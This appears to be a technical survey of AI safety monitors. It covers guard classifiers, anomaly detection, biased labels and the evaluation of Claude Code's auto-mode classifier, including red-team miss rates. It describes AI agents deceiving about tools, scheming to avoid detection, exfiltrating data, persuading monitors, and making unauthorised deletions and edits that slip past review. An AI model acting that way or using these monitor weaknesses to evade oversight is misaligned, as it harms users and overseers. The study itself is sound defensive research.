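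*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) does report a margin for focal loss, measured together with a second term that makes predictions more consistent. The paper's small Polish classifier flags five kinds of content and was tested on a benchmark of 520 prompts. Replacing both terms with ordinary log loss reduced the average F1 over the five kinds from 0.63 to 0.51. More than half of the drop came from vulgar language, which appears in only four of the prompts. Removing the synthetic training examples, which were written in the commanding style of the benchmark's prompts, reduced the average further, to 0.47. Class weights improved results on data like the training set but made them worse on the benchmark.

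*Baszta* also shows a risk of tuning thresholds by F1. Thresholds fitted to part of the benchmark, where 97% of prompts involved crime, made the classifier flag every safe text as criminal. Refitting the thresholds on data that included safe text reduced the false-alarm rate to 5.5%, but average F1 on the benchmark fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

### Natural or balanced proportions

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan. They trained one version on data that was 7.2% unsafe and another on a balanced set, then tested both on 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts.

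| | 7.2% unsafe | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 16,267 | 2,336 |
| Precision | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Recall | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.970 | 0.950 |

The guard trained on 7.2% unsafe data raised one false alarm and missed eight unsafe prompts, while the guard trained on balanced data raised five false alarms and missed five. A difference this small could be chance, but a lower threshold would also produce more false alarms and fewer misses. Both guards flagged a prompt if its predicted probability of being unsafe was above 50%. Balancing the data multiplies the predicted odds that a prompt is unsafe by about 13, so the balanced guard was in effect using a much lower threshold.

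Moving the threshold would probably not remove all of the difference, because the guard trained on 7.2% unsafe data also had higher precision at most levels of recall. Chu and colleagues suggest that natural proportions help a guard avoid overpredicting danger. However, the training sets also differed in size. Each contained about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the larger set had about 15,100 safe ones and the balanced set only about 1,170. The extra safe prompts could explain the higher precision, just as extra legitimate emails helped Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes. A developer could separate the two explanations by keeping all the safe prompts and including each unsafe one 13 times to balance the set.

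The 7.2% rate was also only partly natural, because Chu and colleagues assembled their data to resemble another collection of chatbot conversations. They found 48 unsafe prompts (0.2%) among 21,012 distinct prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot, although they read only the 930 that automatic filters had selected. Most of the other unsafe examples came from an online forum or from a language model that rewrote safe prompts into unsafe ones.

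### Recall on requests that the model would answer

A guard adds little by catching a dangerous request that the protected model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall only on requests that the model would answer:

recall on answered requests = harmful requests that the model answers and the guard flags / harmful requests that the model answers.

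This is recall on only the harmful requests that the protected model wrongly answers. To find those requests, Karne had Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, respond to each request eight times, and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help.

Karne had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. An indirect version might ask how a character in a story could quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbour's finances, while the blunt version asks for a plan to rob her and get away with it. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The table gives the results for Llama Guard 3, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts.

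| Wording | All requests flagged | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Direct | 77% | 83% | 35% |
| Blunt | 94% | 95% | 50% |

Testing Llama Guard 3 only on blunt requests would overstate how much protection it adds. It caught 94% of the 647 blunt requests, but Gemma refused 635 of them without any help. Gemma answered 344 requests only when they were worded more softly, and Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of those. Even when Karne allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, the guard missed 272.

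An indirect request may be less harmful than the original, so Karne had two automatic graders compare Gemma's answers with the original requests. For 86% of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. People who checked a sample rated nearly all the answers in it harmful.

Blunt wording affects the model and the guard in similar ways. Karne measured Gemma's activations along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Softening the 344 requests moved the activations towards the harmless side by an average of 3.8 standard deviations, with the standard deviation measured on ordinary prompts. The activations of Qwen3Guard, another guard model, shifted similarly.

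Karne then computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of the same requests. Adding half of this difference to the guard's activations as it processed other indirect requests raised the share it flagged from 26% to 91%. A difference computed the same way from harmless requests raised the share to 70%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The guard was therefore partly responding to bluntness itself. The indirect versions were also longer and often used fictional settings, so bluntness may not be the only feature involved.

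For a coding agent, the equivalent measure is recall on the wrong deletions the agent would carry out. A test that also counts deletions the agent would have stopped to ask about could make a monitor look much more useful than it is.

### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) treated a model's refusals as a built-in monitor and asked whether other monitors did better. They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts with misleading wording. Some harmful prompts contained slang or a persuasive justification, and some harmless ones contained alarming words, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

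The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as that model had refused.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Word-counting classifier | 23.9% |
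| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Jev | 66.8% |

Latent Guard compares a model's activations with its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It worked much better on activations from just before the reply than on those from the end of the request, but by then it was largely detecting whether the model would refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. The two models' scores ranked these prompts similarly at the end of the request, but just before the reply each model's scores tended to track whether that model refused. A monitor that reads activations at that point is a poor independent check, because wording that gets the model to answer also lowers the monitor's score.

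Part of its advantage also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for standard refusal phrases, and a check of 135 replies counted as answers found only 13 that gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. Counting those refusals correctly would make the model's own behaviour look better.

Comparing two monitors at the same false-alarm rate doesn't show whether they catch the same prompts. A monitor that catches only as many harmful prompts as a model refuses could still be valuable if it catches different ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the harmful prompts that the models had answered. Jev, a commercial model that the researchers gave a written definition of harm, caught 52% of them, so a monitor can add a good deal to a model's own refusals. These figures are imprecise, because only about 24 harmless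 prompts per model determined the threshold.

### Putting each style under both labels

Karne tried to stop Qwen3Guard from relying on bluntness by changing its training data. The new data included 450 of the harmful requests, and Karne kept 197 others for testing. In every version, half of the training examples were harmful, and Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The differences in the table therefore come from which examples the guard trained on, not from the proportion of harmful ones.

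| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, harmless requests with violent words | Recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
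| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |

Rewriting only the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Its training data had included this style only in harmful examples, so it had learned to treat the style as a sign of danger. Rewriting harmless requests in the same three ways removed most of these false alarms and kept most of the gain in recall.

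The hard negatives had the opposite effect, even though their labels were correct. They were 1,350 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Many mentioned a sensitive subject indirectly, as persuasive harmful requests often do. Without any harmful examples worded this way, the guard learned that such wording was safe, and its recall fell from 42% to 4%. When the training data also included the rewritten requests, recall on similar requests stayed high, but the guard lost all of its improvement on the other test sets.

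Fine-tuning also made the guard more likely to flag harmless requests with violent words, such as how to kill a computer process. Karne rewrote 450 such requests in the three styles and added them to the training data as harmless examples. He also penalised changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text. Together, these reduced false alarms on such requests from 9.4% to 4.8%, with recall on answered requests almost unchanged at 88%. Using 1,500 of these requests instead of 450 did not help further. Without ordinary harmless requests in the training data, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts scores close to 1. Karne then had to raise the threshold to 0.9995 to keep false alarms at 1%, and recall fell to 40%.

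The same approach worked on Llama Guard 3. Rewriting only the harmful training requests raised its recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but it flagged 38% of indirect harmless ones. Rewriting both kinds gave 91% recall and cut those false alarms to 1.3%. The guard still flagged 30% of harmless requests with violent words, which fell to 13% after the further changes. The same language model had rewritten the training and test requests, so some of the improvement may come from the guards recognising that model's style. The gains on the other test sets are better evidence that the guards learned something more general.

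Guards can also learn shortcuts from the responses in their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined two public training sets and found that, among responses to harmful prompts, those containing a refusal phrase were almost always labeled harmless. A guard can learn to treat the phrase as a sign of harmlessness, so that adding a refusal to a harmful response changes the guard's label from harmful to harmless. Training examples that refuse first and then give harmful help would contradict this pattern.

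Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar found a similar problem with false alarms. They trained probes on 2,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, many of which sounded alarming. The probes became very good at ignoring alarming words. But when the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts that sounded alarming, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The models themselves refused only 4% of those prompts.

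Suppose a developer collects wrong deletions by running a coding agent in artificial projects with confusing file names. If all the harmless examples came from ordinary users' projects, the monitor could learn another such shortcut, recognising the artificial projects instead of the mistakes. The developer should therefore also include correct clean-ups from the artificial projects and any wrong deletions from real ones.

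## Anomaly detection for failures absent from the training data

A monitor can also learn an agent's normal behavior and flag anything that departs from it. Anomaly detection needs no examples of failure, so it could catch accidents nobody has imagined, such as the deletion of a file named "~". It suits the coding agent's log, where all but about 100 of a million actions are harmless. But an anomaly detector measures how unfamiliar an action is, and unfamiliar actions are often safe.

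### Measuring distance from normal work

One common detector uses a language model's activations:

1. Run the model on many harmless examples and record one activation, h, for each.
2. Compute the average activation, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers rise and fall together.
3. For a new example, compute the Mahalanobis distance, D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).
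4. Flag the example if D is above a threshold, chosen so that few other harmless examples exceed it.

If h were a single number, D would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. When h contains several numbers, D is also larger for unusual combinations of them. Suppose a detector used only the length of a session and the number of files deleted, which have a correlation of 0.9. A session two standard deviations above average on both has a D of 2.1. A session with length two standard deviations below average and deletions two above has a D of 8.9. Neither the length nor the number of deletions is remarkable alone, but that many deletions are rare in such a short session.

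A real activation has thousands of dimensions, which can hide a small departure. For harmless examples, D² averages about the number of dimensions, say 3,600. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, D² has a standard deviation of about 85. A failure that moves the activation by five standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to D², so the detector would probably miss it.

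### Adding a few known anomalies

A developer who has found a few failures can use them without assuming that future failures will look similar. Deep SVDD (2018) trains a neural network to map normal examples as close as possible to a fixed point, and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) extends this method to labeled anomalies. The extended method, Deep SAD, uses a loss of d² for normal examples and 1/d² for known anomalies, where d is the distance from the point. An anomaly at a distance of 0.1 has a loss of 100, but at a distance of 2 the loss is only 0.25. Training pushes the known anomalies away from the point in any direction, whereas an ordinary classifier tends to learn what they have in common.

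Ruff and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by treating one of the ten kinds of image as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The labeled anomalies all came from one of the nine kinds, but the test included all nine. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Labeled anomalies in the training data | Deep SAD | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | – |
| 1% (about 50 images) | 0.73 | 0.56 |
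| 5% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

About 50 anomalies of one kind helped Deep SAD recognise other kinds, while the classifier did little better than guessing. With 5% labeled anomalies, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.77 when 1% of the unlabeled, supposedly normal images were anomalies, and to 0.69 when 20% were. The share of hidden failures in the coding agent's log is far smaller, so this contamination should matter little. But even an AUROC of 0.82 would be much too low for a monitor of rare failures.

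Researchers still build on both methods. For example, *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) adds a statistical significance test for the anomalies these methods flag.

### Training on unrelated outliers

The extra examples need not be failures at all. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained image classifiers on their usual task while also showing them a large, varied collection of unrelated images. The combined loss is

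usual loss on normal examples + λ × outlier loss on unrelated examples,

where λ sets the importance of the second part. For a classifier with ten classes, the outlier loss is lowest when the classifier gives each class a probability of 10%. The classifier therefore learns to be unsure about unfamiliar images, and the detector flags any image for which the highest class probability is low.

The test outliers came from different collections than the training outliers. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, training with outliers cut the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, with the threshold set to catch 90% of outliers, the rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

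The variety of the outliers used in training mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. A developer could try outlier exposure on a coding agent by adding records from unrelated software as outliers, but a wrong deletion probably looks much more like a correct one than those records do.

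### The MOOD benchmark

Developers have already trained existing guard models on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to test whether these guards recognise new kinds. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards and left certain failures out of the training data, as described in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark is MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution").

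The guards trained on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from a public collection, and a language model wrote responses with different levels of harmful intent. The test then used seven kinds of failure that the training data excluded. In four, the prompts themselves were unfamiliar:

- **Jailbreaks:** the model answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example by encoding it.
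- **False reports about tools:** the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed operation succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing the user's data to someone.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security weakness.

In the other three, the prompts were like those in training, but the responses were not:

- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an attempt to avoid detection.
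- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant showers the user with praise instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling behaviour:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

Feng and colleagues combined each guard with two anomaly detectors. The first was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations at the last token of the conversation. The second was the perplexity of a language model they had trained on the safe conversations, which measures how badly that model predicts a text. The combined score was the guard's score plus λ times the anomaly score. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, without using the seven new kinds.

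The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
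| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding both detectors to the guard raised average recall on the new failures by about eight percentage points. The published averages are 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors. These are higher than the averages on new failures because they also include familiar failures, of which the guard alone caught 91%.

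Adding detectors to a small guard can help as much as using a much larger one. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard without them. Among the Gemma models, however, the smallest guard with both detectors had an average recall of 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the largest guard alone. Feng and colleagues suspected that the largest Gemma guard was poorly tuned.

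The benefit also shrank at lower false-alarm rates. In another comparison, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 12 points when the threshold flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations, but by about one point when it flagged 0.5%. The coding agent's monitor needs a rate far lower than 0.5%, and MOOD can't measure performance at that rate because it sets the threshold with only 2,160 safe conversations.

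### Which failures stayed hidden

The main objection to anomaly detection is that a failure on a routine input may not look unusual. In MOOD, however, the monitors missed most failures in three categories where the prompts were unfamiliar. Across all the methods and six underlying models, no monitor caught more than 15% of hidden tool use, 6% of false reports about tools or 4% of insecure code. The monitors did much better on scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, where the prompts were familiar, so an unusual input is neither necessary nor sufficient for detection.

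Average perplexity is better at detecting failures that make much of the output unusual. Sycophantic responses contain flattering words throughout, which raises their average perplexity, but a lie about a tool may occupy only one sentence. In one MOOD example, a user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says it has created the playlist. That statement would be ordinary if the tool had worked. It is anomalous only in combination with the error, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes that signal.

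When Feng and colleagues plotted the internal activations of their largest Qwen guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophancy and controlling behaviour lay near the line, while insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception lay far from it. Adding the Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative gains on those distant groups, but recall on them started near zero and remained very low.

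One possible reason is that the monitor adds the two scores. A guard that has learned to treat tool use as safe gives these conversations low scores, which can cancel out a large distance. Feng and colleagues did not report recall for the distance alone, so their results don't show how much this mattered.

Unusual activations also don't imply danger. The Gemma monitor that used the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but only 1.8% of insecure code. The guard alone flagged no Swahili conversations. The 1% false-alarm rate in the main comparison covers only familiar conversations, so it understates anomaly detectors' false alarms if real users often do unfamiliar but harmless things.

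Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's normal data cut these false alarms to 7.6% without reducing average recall. A developer can thus reduce false alarms from a known source by adding a few examples. But users of a coding agent will keep bringing new programming languages and project layouts, and each could cause a burst of false alarms until someone adds examples of it.

Training on other kinds of failure often helped more than anomaly detection. For each of the seven kinds, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus the other six. On Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the kind left out was 52%, compared with 39% for the original guard with both anomaly detectors. Recall rose to 41% on hidden tool use but was still only 2% on insecure code. Much of the improvement came from similarities between the test sets, since training on one kind of tool deception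 helps a guard recognise the other.

When a coding agent wrongly deletes a "build" folder, both the request and the command may be routine. An activation-based detector could catch the mistake only if the model had read the folder's contents and represented the conflict between those contents and the deletion strongly enough to stand out from normal variation in its activations.

### Labels that come only from flagged cases

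Once a monitor is in use, its developer can retrain it on the failures that reviewers confirm. Credit-card companies do this with fraud, but the labels they collect are badly distorted. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check the 100 cards that the monitor rated most suspicious each day. Investigators phone the cardholders and label the transactions as genuine or fraudulent.

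Other labels arrive later, when cardholders dispute a charge. If nobody disputes a transaction within perhaps a month, the company labels it genuine. A fraud that both the monitor and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data as a genuine transaction, and retraining teaches the monitor to ignore similar frauds.

The same could happen with a coding agent. Suppose its monitor recognises dangerous delete commands but not commands that destroy a file by overwriting it. Reviewers would confirm more and more wrong deletions, while the destructive overwrites would be labelled harmless in the training data. After each retraining, the monitor might score better on the confirmed failures but become less likely to flag an overwritten file.

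Importance weighting does not solve this problem. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried giving each checked transaction a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being checked, but this made alerts less precise. Suspicious transactions are the most likely to be checked, so the method gave the least weight to the probable frauds. The correction worked when they instead chose transactions at random from those above €500, because that selection did not depend on whether a transaction was fraudulent. Weighting also can't supply examples of a kind of fraud that nobody ever checked.

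Alerts were more precise when one classifier was trained on the investigators' recent labels, another was trained on older transactions with delayed labels, and their scores were averaged, than when a single classifier was trained on both sets together. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels ranked the most suspicious cards well but had by far the worst AUROC over all transactions.

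Lenders have a related problem, because they learn whether an applicant will repay a loan only if they approve it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on accepted cases alone can leave it arbitrarily far from the solution that complete labels would give, even if its decisions don't change how anyone behaves. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a bank that refuses to open an account can never confirm that the applicant would have committed fraud. If the bank records every refusal as fraud, its false alarms become mislabeled training examples. A monitor that blocks an agent's deletion creates the same risk unless a reviewer examines what the deletion would have done.

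### Checking cases the monitor did not flag

The remedy is to have reviewers also check a random sample of unflagged cases. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, considered reserving some of the 100 daily checks for this. They rejected fully random checking because it would find too few frauds in the short term. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, ten random checks a day would find about one fraud every 50 days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check transactions that were probably genuine.

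Random checks become more efficient if cases that seem riskier have a higher chance of selection, provided that the developer records each case's chance. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a company's system for screening content, uses this method to estimate its miss rate. If a case had a probability q of being checked, it counts as 1/q cases:

estimated miss rate = weighted number of unflagged failures found / weighted number of all failures found.

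For example, suppose reviewers check every action that the coding agent's monitor flags and find 90 failures. They also check 10% of the 10,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores, where they find one failure, and 0.1% of the remaining 980,000 or so, where they find none. The one failure counts as ten because they checked only a tenth of the actions in its group. The estimated miss rate is therefore 10/(90 + 10), or 10%.

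If they also found one failure in the second group, it would count as 1,000 failures, and the estimate would jump to 92%. *PinSieve* limits extreme weights for this reason, although doing so can bias the estimate. Finding no failures in the second group would be weak evidence that none exist. If the group contained five, the audit would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding any of them. An anomaly detector could help by giving unfamiliar actions a higher chance of review. Its false alarms would take up some of the reviewers' time but would not interrupt the agent.

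### Correcting probabilities after undersampling

Fraud detectors often train on all the known frauds and a random fraction of the genuine transactions, which makes their scores too high. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied this distortion. If the developer keeps a share β of the harmless examples and the monitor gives a score of s, the corrected probability is

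p = s / (s + (1 − s)/β).

The formula multiplies the odds by β, so it is a special case of Elkan's correction. Suppose a developer trains the coding agent's monitor on all 100 failures and a random 1% of the harmless actions, so β is 0.01:

| Monitor's score | Corrected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 34% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 49.7% |

To apply the 0.5% threshold from the earlier cost example, this monitor should flag actions that score above about 34%.

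*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the correction repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

The formula also assumes that every harmless example had the same chance of being kept. A training set of flagged actions breaks this assumption, because harmless actions that look dangerous are much more likely to be included than routine ones. No single value of β can then correct the scores.

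## Claude Code's automatic review of agent actions

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Such frequent requests tire users, so in auto mode a language model reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode was the default for most subscribers, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan.

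Of the monitors covered so far, this one is closest to what the coding agent in the earlier examples needs. It mainly targets failures that happen while an agent is trying to do what the user asked. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared project, and another tried to restructure a live database. The reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, works from written instructions, so real failures are needed mainly to test it.

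### What the classifier reads

Auto mode divides the agent's actions into three groups:

- Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because users can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
- The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

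The instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of stored files, along with a few exceptions. They also treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion.

Auto mode shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's own prose because the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes the results of the agent's actions because they could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

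Anthropic tested two alternatives. The classifier did worse on real failures when it was also given the prose and results, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. It missed the fewest failures when it was given only the commands, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Removing the results also hides useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. An agent might also list the contents of a "build" folder before deleting it, but the input would include only the two commands.

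### Two stages

The classifier first answers a single yes-or-no question, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. This is a cascade, but its second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because only the final instruction changes. Anthropic reported these results:

| | False-alarm rate, 10,000 ordinary actions | Miss rate, 52 real failures | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
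|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the real failures that the first stage caught. If one action in 10,000 is a failure, a million actions would include 100 failures. The first stage alone would catch 93 of them and raise 85,000 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 83 and raise 4,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 50 would be real.

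The second stage therefore removes roughly 7,800 false alarms for each additional failure it lets through. If each of those failures wastes two working days, like the wrong deletion in the earlier example, the second stage is worthwhile when a false alarm wastes more than about seven seconds.

### What a false alarm costs

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one, so a false alarm typically leads to just one retry. Unlike Redwood's story generator, a coding agent may have no good alternative, in which case it has to ask the user.

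Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent would reach 20 false alarms after about 5,000 reviewed actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but after about 235 at the first stage's rate of 8.5%.

The limit also matters for real failures. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that tried a dangerous action three times would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to classify the same action the same way each time.

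A block doesn't show that the classifier prevented harm, because it may be a false alarm. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic took as evidence that auto mode was useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action and 26 reviewed actions per session, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions.

### How much 52 failures can show

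The 17% miss rate is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Narrowing that range to within three percentage points of 17% would take about 600 real failures, and an agent that fails once in 10,000 actions would need about six million actions to produce that many. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

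The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include failures that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the miss rate on new failures could be higher.

The estimate for synthetic data theft is much more precise, with a plausible range of about 4% to 7%, but it covers a different kind of failure. The synthetic examples included sending sensitive data to outside websites and putting passwords in web addresses, often in disguised form. Few ordinary requests could be mistaken for permission to do that, whereas a request to tidy a project does permit some deletions. A developer who tested only on the synthetic set would have estimated a miss rate one third of the rate for real failures.

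### Consent read too broadly

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

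Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no change that helped more than it hurt. More examples of dangerous commands probably wouldn't help either, because the classifier already recognises them. To train this mistake away, a developer could collect pairs of sessions that contain the same command, where the user agreed to it in only one of the two.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) identifies consent as a general problem for these monitors. An agent may work for hours or days on a single request, and a monitor that keeps asking for clearer permission brings back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

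### Repairs after outside attacks

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks in 2026 by inserting failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic then revised the classifier. Most of the revisions gave the classifier more information, such as whether an upload's destination was public. Before a command runs, the classifier now also sees any unsaved code changes the command could discard.

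Apollo then tested the revised classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the original classifier had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original missed 12 of every 100 attacks, the revised version would miss about six of those 12 and two of the other 88, or eight in total. Anthropic reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets of attacks combined.

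The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that the changes did more than block particular examples. However, Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the revised classifier, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more actions of every kind. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. Redwood's classifier became harder to attack without measurably improving on ordinary stories, and Anthropic's may not have improved on ordinary agent actions either.

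Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

### A stress test with 81% misses

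In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about what the agent could act on. The requests covered four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling stale computing jobs, restarting faulty services and deleting old stored files. Some named a single target, while others could apply to many. A fixed rule determined what the user had authorised. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only the user's own jobs with that ticket number.

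The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Allowed anyway | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, never reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the unreviewed file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. Users can normally reverse such an edit, but in some projects these files control live systems, and an edit may do damage before anyone reviews it.

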